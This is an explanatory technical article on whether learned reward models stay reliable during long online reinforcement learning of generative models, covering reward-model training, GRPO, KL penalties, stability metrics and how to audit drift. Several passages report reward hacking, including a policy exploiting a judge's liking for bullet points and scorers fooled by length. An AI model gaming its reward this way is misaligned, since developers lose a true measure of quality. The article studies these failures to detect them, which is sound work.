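# Whether a learned reward signal stays stable over long online reinforcement learning runs for generative models

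## Learned rewards and the online training loop

Reinforcement learning with a learned reward trains models that generate text, images or video. The model produces outputs, a second model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the first model so that high-scoring outputs become more likely. Developers use this method when people can recognize a good output, such as a helpful answer or a good-looking picture, but nobody can write a formula for one. The scorer replaces human raters, who could never rate the millions of outputs in a long run. But the outputs change during training, so a scorer that approximated human judgment well at the start may do so badly later.

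### Policies and reward models

The model being trained is called the *policy*. For a prompt $x$, it assigns a probability $\pi(y \mid x)$ to every possible output $y$, and sampling from the policy means drawing an output according to those probabilities. A language model builds its output one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, so the probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. Most image and video generators instead remove noise in many small steps, but they also define a distribution over outputs for each prompt. In the basic set-up, each prompt is a complete episode in which the policy produces one output and receives one score, and the next prompt does not depend on either.

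The score comes from a *reward model*. OpenAI's researchers described the standard recipe in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), the paper on InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. They took a language model already fine-tuned on human demonstrations and replaced its final layer, which predicts the next token, with one that outputs a single number. Labelers ranked four to nine answers to the same prompt. The researchers then split each ranking into pairs of a preferred answer $y_w$ and a less preferred one $y_l$, which gives six pairs for four answers and 36 for nine.

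To get from pairs to scores, the researchers used a model of paired comparisons that Bradley and Terry published in 1952. If $r(x,y)$ is the score, the probability that a person prefers $y_w$ is

$$P(y_w \succ y_l \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

Equal scores mean a 50% chance, a lead of one point means 73%, and a lead of two points 88%. Training looks for the scores that make the labelers' actual choices most probable, which is the same as minimizing the loss

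$$\mathcal{L} = -\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big)\big].$$

The loss is 0.13 for a pair in which the reward model scores the preferred answer two points higher than the other, and 2.13 when it scores the preferred answer two points lower, so training mostly corrects pairs that the model ranks incorrectly.

A learned reward model is a fairly rough measure of human preference, even on outputs like those it was trained on. InstructGPT's labelers agreed with one another about 73% of the time. When the researchers trained reward models on four groups of labelers and tested them on a fifth, the models predicted the fifth group's choices with about 70% accuracy.

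Only differences between scores appear in the loss. Add 5 to every score and it doesn't change. One can even add a different constant for each prompt, as *Poolwise* (2026) shows, and leave both the loss and the ranking of answers within each prompt exactly as they were. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, put this in statistical terms: pairwise data identify reward differences and nothing else. The zero point is therefore wherever somebody chooses to put it. OpenAI's team shifted the scores so that human demonstrations averaged zero. A score of 3 doesn't by itself make an answer good, and a 3 on one prompt need not beat a 2 on another. (A scorer that learns by regression from numerical ratings has less of this freedom, because the ratings pin down the level.)

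### Other scorers, and checks that need no learning

A *judge* is a language model prompted or trained to grade outputs, often using a *rubric*, a written list of criteria. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), each prompt has its own weighted criteria, and the judge answers yes or no to each. The reward rises with each desirable property the judge finds and falls with each undesirable one.

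*Learned answer verifiers* only decide whether a final answer matches a reference answer. This is not trivial, because the same mathematical object can be written in many ways. *Reasoning over mathematical objects* (2026) covers two kinds of verifier: models fine-tuned for the task and general-purpose language models prompted to do it.

Image preference scorers such as ImageReward, PickScore and HPSv3 are existing vision-language networks fine-tuned on human preferences between images. *HPSv3++* (2026), a successor to HPSv3, uses the same pairwise loss described above. Video developers tend to score different qualities separately. *A Systematic Post-Train Framework for Video Generation* (2026) trains reward models for aesthetics and for agreement with the prompt, with separate models for video and still images. *Video Generation Models* (2026), a survey, describes a similar combination of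 prompt adherence, plausible motion and visual fidelity in Seedance 1.0, a large commercial system.

Programmatic checks, such as running code against unit tests or comparing a boxed number with the known answer, apply the same rule at update 10,000 as at update 1. DeepSeek used such checks for the reasoning tasks in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). Its researchers avoided neural reward models on those tasks because they had seen that these models were prone to *reward hacking* in large-scale training (the policy earns a high score through some feature that doesn't bring the intended quality), and because retraining them takes a lot of computing. They did use learned preference rewards for general requests, but only in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps of the final stage, because they found that more steps with these rewards could lead to hacking.

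Rule-based rewards also have faults. *From Accuracy to Robustness* (2025) reports that in mathematics, rule-based verifiers often reject correct answers, and do so more often as the policy gets stronger. It also finds that learned verifiers are more accurate on a fixed test set but easier to exploit during training. Some developers combine the two. In *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026), code checks every criterion that only requires matching an extracted value, and a judge model handles the rest. Code can't check whether a reply is sympathetic or a photograph is well composed, so those qualities need a learned scorer.

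Such a scorer outputs the *proxy reward*, which stands in for the output's actual quality, the *true reward*. Measuring the true reward throughout a run would mean paying people to compare outputs repeatedly. To avoid this expense, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human judges. This *gold reward model* labeled 100,000 pairs of outputs, and the researchers trained smaller proxies, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on the labels. They then optimized policies against a proxy while tracking the gold score, so they could detect *overoptimization*, which is training past the point where the true reward starts to fall as the proxy reward rises. One limitation is that the gold model is itself a neural network of the same family as the proxies. The experiment measures how far a proxy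 departs from the gold model, and people may differ from the proxy in ways that the gold model doesn't.

### One step of the loop

DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which DeepSeek trained purely by reinforcement learning, is an example of the online training loop. Each update used a batch of 32 questions with 16 sampled answers each, 512 answers in all. The scorer gave every answer a number based on rules, but the loop is the same with a learned scorer. The algorithm turned these numbers into *advantages*, which measure how much better or worse an answer did than expected. It then updated the policy's parameters to make answers with positive advantages more probable and the others less probable. The updated policy generated the next answers.

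Training is *online* when the data is sampled from the current policy. In an earlier paper, *DeepSeekMath* (2024), DeepSeek's researchers fine-tuned one model on correct answers from the initial model and another on correct answers from the current policy. The two did about equally well early in training, but the online one later did clearly better. Early on, the current policy and the initial model are nearly identical, so it hardly matters which one supplies the data.

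"Better than expected" needs an expectation. Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), the algorithm behind InstructGPT, gets one from a *value function*, a second network, typically about as large as the policy, which learns alongside it to predict the reward. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which the *DeepSeekMath* paper introduced, does without that network. It samples a group of $G$ outputs for the same prompt and compares them with each other:

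$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}.$$

Suppose four answers to one prompt score 2.5, 1.9, 1.9 and 1.7. The mean is 2.0 and the standard deviation 0.3.

| Output | Score | Score minus mean | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2.5 | +0.5 | +1.67 |
| B | 1.9 | −0.1 | −0.33 |
| C | 1.9 | −0.1 | −0.33 |
| D | 1.7 | −0.3 | −1.00 |

The update makes A more likely, D less likely, and B and C slightly less likely. If the scores had been 102.5, 101.9, 101.9 and 101.7, the advantages would be identical, so the arbitrary zero point of a pairwise reward model does not affect the update. Dividing by the standard deviation also removes the scale, so scores of 7, 1, 1 and −1 would give the same advantages. GRPO therefore uses only the order of the outputs and their relative spacing.

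Both algorithms also limit how far one batch of outputs can move the policy. They compute the ratio of each token's probability under the new policy to its probability under the policy that sampled it. Once this ratio moves outside a fixed range around 1 in the direction the advantage favors, moving it further does not increase the objective.

### The penalty for moving away

A second restraint acts over the whole run. Developers commonly maximize the reward minus a penalty for distance from a *reference policy* $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, usually the supervised model with which training began:

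$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{x}\Big[\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\, r(x,y) \;-\; \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big)\Big].$$

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence in this formula is the average of $\log \pi(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)$ over outputs sampled from the current policy, measured in nats. If a typical output is ten times as likely under the policy as under the reference, the divergence is about 2.3 nats. In practice, training code estimates it by computing the log probabilities of sampled outputs under both models and taking the difference. PPO implementations usually subtract the penalty from the reward token by token, whereas GRPO puts it directly into the loss.

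According to *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part I* (2023), the penalty keeps the policy from settling too early on one kind of answer and keeps its outputs near the samples the reward model was trained on. Its effect in a given run depends on $\beta$. *DeepSeekMath* used 0.04. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), Anthropic's researchers used 0.001. The divergence typically stayed below 100 nats, so the penalty rarely came to more than a tenth of a point of reward, and they suspected that they could have left it out. Some developers now leave it out. In *Regularization in RL, Why RL Generalizes, and Why SFT Forgets*, Lambert lists the 2026 recipes for GLM-5 and Kimi K3 among those with no such penalty, though he is mainly discussing models that learn from verifiable rewards and tool use.

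### How long is a long run?

Papers usually report the length of a run as a number of updates. *Autorubric* (2026) reports a small demonstration with a rubric judge that took 50 steps and about $12 in judging costs. *HPSv3* (2025) reports training an image generator against its scorer for 300 iterations. DeepSeek-R1-Zero went through 10,400 updates. These counts aren't directly comparable. DeepSeek sampled 8,192 answers at a time and split them into 16 batches, so its 10,400 updates correspond to 650 rounds of fresh sampling, whereas in *DeepSeekMath* each round was used for a single update. An update at a high learning rate also moves the policy further than one at a low rate.

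KL divergence from the starting policy is a closer measure of how much the policy has changed. Gao and colleagues found that, without a penalty, it grows roughly with the square of the number of steps, so twice the training means about four times the divergence. It is also hard to compare across methods. The simplest way to optimize against a scorer is to draw $n$ outputs and keep the best one, which gives a divergence of $\log n - (n-1)/n$ nats, or about 6 for the best of 1,000 and 10 for the best of 60,000. Reinforcement learning needs far more divergence for the same improvement. A policy can also drift in ways that affect neither the proxy reward nor the true one, or change its behavior a great deal through a small, targeted shift.

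Logged KL values can also mislead when the reference policy changes during training. In DeepSeek-R1-Zero's run, the researchers replaced the reference policy with the latest policy every 400 steps. The KL curve from such a run drops back to zero at each replacement, so it can look stable while the policy moves far from its starting point.

One can also measure a run's length in rounds of reward retraining. The *DeepSeekMath* paper gives an algorithm with three nested loops. The innermost loop updates the policy one or more times on a batch of outputs, the middle loop samples and scores new batches, and the outermost loop resets the reference policy and trains the reward model further on the policy's recent outputs, mixed with 10% of older data. If the reward model is frozen, the count stays at zero however many updates the policy takes. In a run of 10,000 updates with 20 evenly spaced retrainings,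 the reward model is at most about 500 updates out of date. A run of 2,000 updates with no retraining ends with a reward model 2,000 updates out of date, so it is the longer run when measured by how out of date the reward model gets.

Most scorers are out of date before the first update because they learned from human judgments of earlier models' outputs. Training then moves the policy further from the outputs people compared. Most of InstructGPT's comparisons came from supervised policies, and only some from policies trained with reinforcement learning. Image scorers such as HPSv3 learned largely from pictures by older generators. Weng, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Generator-Aligned Reward Modeling with Target-Aware Bounded Optimization for Visual Generation*, consider scorers that learn from real images and videos but are used to score generated ones, a mismatch that can widen as training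 changes the generator. *DeepSeekMath* retrains its reward model because the old one may no longer be good enough to supervise the current policy as training continues.

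## What it means for a reward signal to be stable, and how to measure it

Three things can change while a reward model is in use: the policy $\pi_t$ whose outputs it scores, the scoring function $r_t$, and the standard of quality $r^*_t$ that the scores are meant to reflect, where $t$ is the training step. Keeping the scoring function fixed is neither necessary nor sufficient for it to score the policy's current outputs correctly, so "stable" is ambiguous unless we specify what must stay the same. Five properties cover the common meanings.

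### Five properties

*Agreement* is the probability that the scorer puts two fresh outputs in the same order as the true standard does:

$$A_t = \Pr\big[\,r_t(x,y) > r_t(x,y') \;\big|\; r^*_t(x,y) > r^*_t(x,y')\,\big], \qquad y,y' \sim \pi_t(\cdot\mid x).$$

Measuring agreement requires a trusted source, usually people, to compare pairs of outputs. The prompt $x$ comes from the training prompts, and both outputs come from the current policy. Random scores give 50% agreement. The highest achievable agreement is well below 100% when the labels are noisy, as InstructGPT's were.

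*Calibration* is a match between reported probabilities and observed frequencies. Of all the answers with a score of 0.8, 80% should be correct. The usual measure, *expected calibration error* (ECE), sorts the $n$ scores into bins and averages the mismatch, weighting each bin by the number of scores $n_b$ in it:

$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{n}\,\big|\bar p_b - \bar c_b\big|.$$

Here $\bar p_b$ is the mean reported probability in bin $b$ and $\bar c_b$ is the share of those answers that are correct. If half the answers score 0.9 and 80% of them are correct, while the other half score 0.3 and 30% are correct, the ECE is 0.05. A pairwise reward model's scores have no meaningful zero point, so the test uses the probabilities $\sigma(r(x,y)-r(x,y'))$ that it gives for pairs. A scorer that gives every answer the overall success rate has an ECE of zero, even though it doesn't distinguish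 correct answers from incorrect ones. Researchers therefore often add the *Brier score*, the mean squared difference between the reported probability and the outcome (1 or 0), which also penalizes uninformative scores.

*Discrimination* is the spread of scores among outputs for one prompt, relative to the scorer's own noise:

$$D_t = \mathbb{E}_x\!\left[\frac{\mathrm{sd}_{y\sim\pi_t}\big(\bar r_t(x,y)\big)}{s_t(x)}\right],$$

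where $\bar r_t$ averages repeated scorings of the same output and $s_t$ is the standard deviation among those repeats. A judge that writes out its reasoning before grading will often give a different grade the second time. A conventional reward model returns the same number every time, so for that kind of scorer one has to vary something irrelevant, such as formatting, or compare several reward models trained from different random seeds.

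The ratio matters more than the spread. If two outputs really differ by 0.3 points and each score carries noise with a standard deviation of 0.1, the scorer ranks them correctly 98% of the time. If the difference shrinks to 0.03, that falls to 58%. GRPO then makes matters worse, since dividing by the group's standard deviation stretches scores that are mostly noise into advantages of the usual size. Even a perfect checker can fail to discriminate. Pu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Explore More, Drift Less*, calculate that when a policy solves a task 5% of the time, a group of eight attempts has only a 34% chance of containing both a success and a failure. In all other groups the scores are equal and the policy learns nothing from them. (Learned scorers can lose their spread late in a run, which is called saturation.)

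*Constancy of the scorer* means that $r_t$ is the same function as $r_0$, apart from a constant for each prompt. To test it, one scores a fixed set of outputs with each version of the scorer and counts the pairs whose order has flipped. A frozen file of weights passes automatically. A judge that runs on another company's servers may fail, because the company can replace the model and someone on the developer's team can edit the prompt or rubric.

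*Constancy of the target* means that $r^*_t$ does not change over time. To measure it, labelers judge the fixed outputs again. People contradict themselves even over a short interval, so only reversals beyond that normal rate count as a change in the target. New labeling guidelines can change the target. Experience could too, because people who have got used to better video generators may notice faults they once overlooked. This probably affects ratings on an absolute scale more than comparisons, since a clip can drop from five stars to three and still beat the clip it beat before.

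### Cases that test the definitions

Suppose a frozen scorer counts words, and the true quality of an answer rises with length up to 300 words and falls after that. At the start, the policy writes answers of 100 to 250 words, and the scorer ranks every pair correctly. Training favors longer answers, so the mean score keeps rising. Once answers run to between 350 and 500 words, the scorer ranks every pair incorrectly. Agreement has fallen from 100% to zero, although neither the scoring function nor the target has changed. Discrimination is intact, because the scores are still free of noise and as widely spread as before.

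Conversely, a retrained scorer can change while remaining equally accurate on the policy's current outputs. Suppose a new version reverses the ranking of 15% of the pairs in the fixed set, mostly pairs of early outputs that the policy no longer produces, while agreement on current outputs stays at 72%. The developer still has to plot the mean reward as two separate curves, because the two versions can have different zero points and scales.

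Some judges compare outputs with each other, and the reward is the share of comparisons that an output wins against the policy's other samples for the same prompt. Every win for one sample is a loss for another, so the mean reward is always one half (counting a tie as half a win), and the reward curve stays flat however much the policy improves. The policy still learns, because individual outputs win more or less often than half the time. Measuring its improvement requires a fixed opponent, such as outputs saved from the starting policy. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a five-point lead over the saved outputs already gives a win rate of 99.3%, so a fixed opponent also stops being informative after enough progress.

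A rising mean score can reflect real improvement. In *Calibrated Decision Rewards*, Agnihotri and Kapoor (2026) trained a small language model on a judge's scores, and its accuracy on 500 held-out math problems, graded against the answer key, rose from 72.2% to 76.8%. Someone who saw only the mean reward curve could not tell that run from the word-counting one.

Mean reward doesn't measure any of the five properties. Its level depends on an arbitrary zero point, and it contains no information about the spread of rewards or how often highly scored answers are correct. A change in the mean could come from the policy, the scorer or the mix of prompts.

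A scorer can also lose calibration without any change in its rankings. Doubling every score preserves the rankings but turns a predicted preference of 73% into one of 88%, so a calibrated scorer becomes overconfident while its agreement stays the same. *Calibrated Preference Learning* (2026) measured both properties on RewardBench 2, a public benchmark for reward models, and found that well-calibrated models tend to be accurate too, though some do well on only one measure. How much calibration matters depends on the algorithm. Standard GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the scores, which removes their scale, but Agnihotri and Kapoor used a variant that skips this step, so the size of a score difference affects the update.

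### Failures that begin in the policy

*Reward drift* is a change in how scores relate to true quality. Long runs also fail in ways unrelated to the scorer, even when the rewards are programmatic.

Huang, Wu and colleagues (2026) give a clear example in *ARMOR*. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, an open math model, on problems whose final answers a program can check. The training reward, answer correctness, rose steadily, but accuracy on the 2024 AIME, a set of competition problems used for validation, rose at first and then fell. The same rule graded both sets, so neither the scorer nor the target changed. The policy had learned solution patterns that earn reward on the training problems but generalize poorly to others. Huang and colleagues call this over-optimization and distinguish it from reward hacking, which requires a gap between the reward and the evaluation metric.

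I think the distinction is worth keeping because the two problems need different tests, even though a correct final answer is only a proxy for sound reasoning and did not always indicate it.

 

In this run, an audit of the reward on training outputs would have found nothing wrong, but tests on held-out problems showed the decline, so a developer needs both checks.

The remedies differ as well. Huang and colleagues restarted from the best checkpoint with KL penalties of various strengths. Coefficients from 0.001 to 0.1 only delayed the decline, and a coefficient of 1.0 prevented it but also stopped the policy from improving. The usual penalty is large when the policy produces outputs that the reference would rarely produce. It is small when the policy abandons solution methods that the reference had, and the policy abandoned many. A better scorer would not have helped either. Training continued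 for another 200 steps after they put one correct answer from the reference policy into every group and adjusted the objective to match. AIME accuracy rose from 37.1% to 43.0%, though both figures are inflated because they chose the checkpoints by that same score.

Pu and colleagues use *policy drift* to mean that the policy's sampling distribution moves away from the one the update assumes. They trained coding agents on a small pool of tasks that the agents revisited many times, with unit tests as the reward, and they name four causes of this drift. The objective may lack a penalty that anchors the policy. Developers may reuse one batch for several updates. The loss may average over each attempt separately, which gives the tokens of long attempts less weight. Partial-credit rewards may contain errors. Only the last cause concerns the reward, and Pu and colleagues avoid it by rewarding only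 attempts that pass every test.

*Entropy collapse* happens when the policy puts nearly all its probability on a few outputs. It is easy to mistake for a loss of discrimination in the scorer, because nearly identical outputs get nearly identical scores. Scoring a saved, varied set of outputs distinguishes the two. If those scores are as spread out as before, the policy has narrowed but the scorer still discriminates.

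*Training–inference mismatch* is a software problem. Developers often generate outputs with one program and compute updates with another, and the two can assign slightly different probabilities to the same tokens. The updates then rest on incorrect probability ratios. Developers can detect the mismatch without labels by comparing the two programs' log probabilities on the same outputs.

### Auditing a run

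To find reward drift, a developer has to check the reward model against a trusted source during the run. Every few hundred updates, the developer draws prompts at random from the training mix and samples two outputs for each from the current policy. Labelers pick the better output without seeing the scores or the training step. The reward model scores the same pairs, and the developer plots how often it agrees with the labelers at each step checked.

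The number of pairs limits what such a plot can show. With $n$ pairs and observed agreement $p$, the 95% interval is about

$$p \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}},$$

which for 400 pairs and 70% agreement is 4.5 points either way. The difference between two such audits has an interval of about 6.4 points either way, so an apparent fall from 70% to 65% could easily be chance. Detecting a real fall of that size four times out of five would take about 1,400 pairs in each audit. A cheaper option is to fit a line through many audits. Ten evenly spaced audits of 400 pairs can estimate a steady decline over the whole run to within about 4.5 points.

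Noisy labels make a decline in the scorer's accuracy look smaller than it is. If two labelers agree 73% of the time, and their errors are independent and equally likely on every pair, each one is right about 84% of the time. Under those assumptions, a 10-point fall in the scorer's true accuracy is measured as a fall of about 7 points.

Agreement can also fall because the pairs have become harder. Late in a run, the policy's outputs may resemble each other more, so people have trouble ranking them too. If two labelers judge each pair, the developer can check whether their agreement with each other has fallen by a similar amount. It also helps to relabel and rescore some pairs from the first audit in every later one. The new labels show whether the target has moved, and the new scores show whether the scorer has changed.

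Some scoring errors do more damage than others. Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026) showed in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* that, for a simplified policy, an output scoring below the policy's current average generally loses probability, so an incorrect score there usually does no harm. An audit can therefore separately count the pairs in which the worse output scored above both the better output and that average.

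The same analysis gives a reason to repeat the audit. Shang and colleagues prove that errors on outputs the policy almost never produces at the start have a negligible effect over a fixed training time. But the starting probability below which this holds shrinks exponentially as training time grows, so the guarantee is of little use in a long run. An audit at step 0 would rarely sample such outputs.

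### Why a benchmark score cannot replace the audit

Reward model benchmarks also measure ranking accuracy on a fixed set of outputs with known labels. A frozen reward model gets the same score at step 10,000 as at step 0, so the score can't show drift. The score might still be useful if it predicted which reward models train good policies, but the evidence for that is mixed.

*How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) found that among the top models, higher scores on the original RewardBench correlated with worse results after reinforcement learning. In *RewardBench 2*, Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) introduced a harder benchmark in which the reward model must pick the one correct answer out of four on most tasks. They had 113 reward models each choose the best of 16 outputs, and benchmark scores correlated at 0.87 with the quality of the chosen outputs. They then used 17 reward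 models to train policies with PPO. Benchmark scores could be used to identify the poor reward models, but all those scoring between 49.8 and 68.5 produced about equally good policies. Some of the highest-scoring reward models did badly because they came from a different base model than the policy or were trained on different prompts.

Choosing the best of 16 outputs diverges from the original policy by only about 1.8 nats, so the reward model judges outputs that the starting policy already produces. This may partly explain why the benchmark predicts the results of best-of-16 selection so much better than those of training. The PPO results are also weak evidence about long runs, because Malik and colleagues reported the best intermediate checkpoint for each reward model, which hides any later decline.

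Shang and colleagues trained four small language models with 13 reward models each, using another reward model as a stand-in for the true reward. The correlation between a reward model's ranking accuracy and the gain in true reward stayed below 0.4 and was sometimes negative. This held even when they measured accuracy on the training prompts and ignored errors that are harmless under their theory.

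Part of the explanation is that training on an accurate reward does not always work best. In one of their simulations, the best output has a true reward of 1, a mediocre one has 0.8 and all the rest have −1. If the mediocre output is more likely at the start, a policy trained on the true reward first concentrates on it and stalls there. A policy trained on a scorer that wrongly gives the mediocre output −1 moves directly to the best one. So even if an on-policy audit finds high agreement, which means that the signal favors the right output in the pairs people checked, the policy may still learn slowly from that signal.

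*R-Align* (Lai, Huang et al., 2026) compared two judges, Qwen3-14B and RRM-32B, that write a rationale before choosing the better answer. They scored within 0.6 points of each other on three benchmarks. Each judge then supervised a separate training run of the same 8-billion-parameter policy, and the reward rose steadily in both runs. The policy trained with Qwen3-14B kept improving on outside tests, while the one trained with RRM-32B collapsed.

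Lai and colleagues traced the difference to the rationales. On one benchmark, 59% of RRM-32B's correct choices came with a rationale that missed the real reason, such as praising an answer's bullet points when it was better because it was kind. For Qwen3-14B the figure was 40%. A policy can exploit a judge's preference for bullet points even if it leads the judge to the right answer on the benchmark. Across the judges they tested, accuracy alone had a correlation of only 0.22 to 0.38 with training results, while accuracy that also required a sound rationale had a correlation of 0.92 to 0.96. The higher correlations are based on a handful of judges, some of which Lai and colleagues had trained to give sound rationales, and a single language model both wrote the reference rationales and graded the judges against them.

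Better benchmarks may narrow the gap. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026), which tests whether reward models can follow individual users' preferences, reports that its scores correlate more closely with PPO results than those of other benchmarks. That would help a developer choose a reward model before a run, but it would not show whether the model still works halfway through.

### A reward checked on every training sample

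Agnihotri and Kapoor came close to a complete audit. They tested a scorer built by their employer, FuturixAI. It is a 26-billion-parameter language model with an extra output layer that gives probabilities for a list of options. They asked it whether each final answer was correct, once with the options in each order, and averaged the two results to cancel any preference for the option listed first. They then adjusted the probabilities with two parameters fitted on 1,024 labeled answers from four other language models, and froze everything after that.

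The researchers trained Qwen3-1.7B as the policy on 5,584 math problems for 100 steps. Each step used 32 problems with eight answers per problem, for a total of 25,600 answers. The scorer had no access to the answer key, but the researchers logged whether each answer was correct. For comparison, they ran the same training with a judge that used the same base model, prompt and calibration procedure but took its probabilities from the model's ordinary next-token predictions.

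| Measured on the policy's own answers | Calibrated reward | Next-token judge |
|---|---|---|
| Expected calibration error | 0.074 | 0.141 |
| Brier score | 0.077 | 0.106 |
| Chance that a correct answer outscores an incorrect one | 95.6% | 94.3% |
| Finds the only correct answer among eight | 59.3% | 52.3% |
| Mean reward minus true accuracy, over the run | −0.04 to −0.06 | −0.09 to −0.13 |

The bottom row is the most direct evidence of stability. The mean calibrated reward was always four to six points below accuracy, and that gap did not widen or change sign as the policy improved. If the policy had learned to exploit the scorer, the mean reward would have risen faster than accuracy. The two can be compared because the calibrated reward is a probability of being correct, so its mean should equal accuracy. An ordinary reward model can't be checked this way because its mean score has no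 true value to match.

However, the gap is an average, so errors in opposite directions can cancel out. It is also the only one of these measures that Agnihotri and Kapoor report step by step. The others pool all 25,600 answers, so they could hide a gradual loss of ranking accuracy.

The better-calibrated reward did not clearly train a better policy. Accuracy on the held-out problems was 76.8% with it and 75.5% with the next-token judge (95% interval for the difference, −0.5 to 3.1 points). Training directly on the answer key gave 76.9%, and random rewards gave 72.8%. Agnihotri and Kapoor point out that in 57% of the groups the eight answers were all correct or all wrong, and in those groups neither scorer was much use for guiding training.

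Calibration also depended on the problems. In a second experiment, the policy trained for 50 steps on the 1,758 problems that it mostly failed at the start. The same frozen scorer gave a mean probability of 0.28 when the true accuracy was 0.17, so it had gone from slightly underconfident to clearly overconfident. It still ranked answers fairly well, scoring a correct answer above an incorrect one 89% of the time. A policy that moves toward unfamiliar outputs could cause a similar shift even if the problems stay the same.

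One hundred steps is a short run, with less than a sixth as many rounds of fresh sampling as DeepSeek-R1-Zero's. The experiment also used a single random seed, and the scorer was about fifteen times as large as the policy, which may have made it hard to exploit. Most importantly, math problems have known answers, so checking all 25,600 samples cost almost nothing. Essays and images have no answer key, so a developer would have to pay people to compare a few hundred pairs at a time, and samples that small have wide error margins.

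## Why a fixed reward model loses accuracy as the policy changes

As the word-counting example showed, a frozen reward model can lose accuracy just because the policy's outputs change. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) argues that developers should expect this even if they start with unlimited preference data.

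### The argument

The argument has three premises:

1. Developers fit the reward model to outputs of the starting policy $\pi^1$.
2. No setting of the reward model's parameters reproduces the true human reward exactly.
3. Training changes the policy, so by step $i$ the reward model scores outputs of a different policy $\pi^i$.

A model that can't be right everywhere has to trade errors on some outputs against errors on others, and the best trade depends on which outputs are common. Write $\mathcal{L}^{\pi}(\theta)$ for the average pairwise loss of a reward model with parameters $\theta$ on pairs of outputs from policy $\pi$. Two settings of the parameters matter here:

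$$\theta^\circ = \arg\min_\theta \mathcal{L}^{\pi^1}(\theta), \qquad \theta^* = \arg\min_\theta \mathcal{L}^{\pi^i}(\theta).$$

Collecting more comparisons of starting outputs brings the fitted parameters closer to $\theta^\circ$. But the current update needs $\theta^*$, which by definition does at least as well on current outputs:

$$\mathcal{L}^{\pi^i}(\theta^\circ) \ge \mathcal{L}^{\pi^i}(\theta^*).$$

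An estimate is *inconsistent* if it doesn't approach the right value as the data grow. After the first update, the fitted parameters are generally an inconsistent estimate of $\theta^*$, and the policy update computed from them is generally inconsistent too. Ackermann and colleagues conclude that the procedure may not reach the best policy even with unlimited labels and training.

The two sides of the inequality can be equal, because different sets of outputs can have the same best fit. The argument therefore shows that lasting harm is possible, but not how large it is. The argument also concerns the loss, which can rise without any change in the rankings. Finally, $\theta^*$ is only the best approximation to the true reward for the current outputs, and Ackermann and colleagues don't claim that a policy trained with it would be optimal.

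Whether the first and third premises hold depends on how a developer runs the training. The first is false if the developer retrains the reward model on recent outputs, as in the *DeepSeekMath* algorithm. Many preference datasets combine outputs from several policies, which gives the reward model a wider range of examples, but they usually don't include outputs from the final policy. A strong KL penalty weakens the third premise. The second premise is the most disputed.

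### A scorer that can only draw straight lines

This illustrative example uses numbers chosen for easy arithmetic. Each output has a single feature $z$, such as how detailed an answer is. Under the starting policy, $z$ follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, written $N(0,1)$. The true value of an output is $z - z^2/8$, so more detail helps up to $z=4$ and hurts beyond that. The scorer can only be a straight line in $z$. Fitting it by least squares to unlimited data from the starting policy gives $z - 0.125$.

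Now suppose training moves the policy to $N(m,1)$, which has the same spread but a higher mean.

| Policy mean $m$ | Mean score | Mean true value | Pairs ranked correctly | Best straight line for these outputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.125 | −0.125 | about 100% | $z - 0.125$ |
| 2 | 1.875 | 1.375 | 99.8% | $0.5z + 0.375$ |
| 4 | 3.875 | 1.875 | 50% | $1.875$ (flat) |
| 5 | 4.875 | 1.75 | 8% | $3 - 0.25z$ |
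| 8 | 7.875 | −0.125 | about 0% | $7.875 - z$ |

The true values of two outputs $z$ and $z'$ differ by $(z-z')\big(1-(z+z')/8\big)$, so the scorer, which always ranks the larger $z$ higher, is correct exactly when $z+z'$ is below 8. That sum has mean $2m$ and variance 2, so the probability of a correct ranking, shown in the ranking column, is $\Phi\big((8-2m)/\sqrt2\big)$, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution.

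The last column shows the difference between $\theta^\circ$ and $\theta^*$. A straight line fits each policy's outputs well, with a mean squared error of about 0.03 for the best line in each row. But the best line changes as the policy changes, so the original line's error grows from 0.03 at the start to 5.0 at $m=4$ and 68 at $m=8$. More data from the starting policy would not help, because the scorer already has the best line for that policy.

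As with the word-counting scorer, the drop in true value can't be detected from the scores. Their mean keeps rising after the mean true value peaks, and their standard deviation is always 1. By $m=8$, the mean score has risen eight points and the mean true value has returned exactly to its starting value.

Ackermann and colleagues produced a similar failure in a small experiment. Each output was a point in a square, the true reward was a surface with many bumps, and the reward model was a neural network with one hidden layer of four units, far too small to reproduce the bumps. The reward model ranked the starting policy's outputs well, but its ranking accuracy dropped quickly as the policy changed, and the true reward rose and then fell. This confirms the mechanism for a reward model that is clearly too simple, but one with billions of parameters may behave differently.

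### Can the reward model represent the true reward?

If the scorer in the example could also use a $z^2$ term, it would learn the true formula from unlimited data from the starting policy. It would then rank outputs correctly at $m=8$, even though the starting policy almost never produces such outputs, so the shift alone would cause no lasting loss of accuracy.

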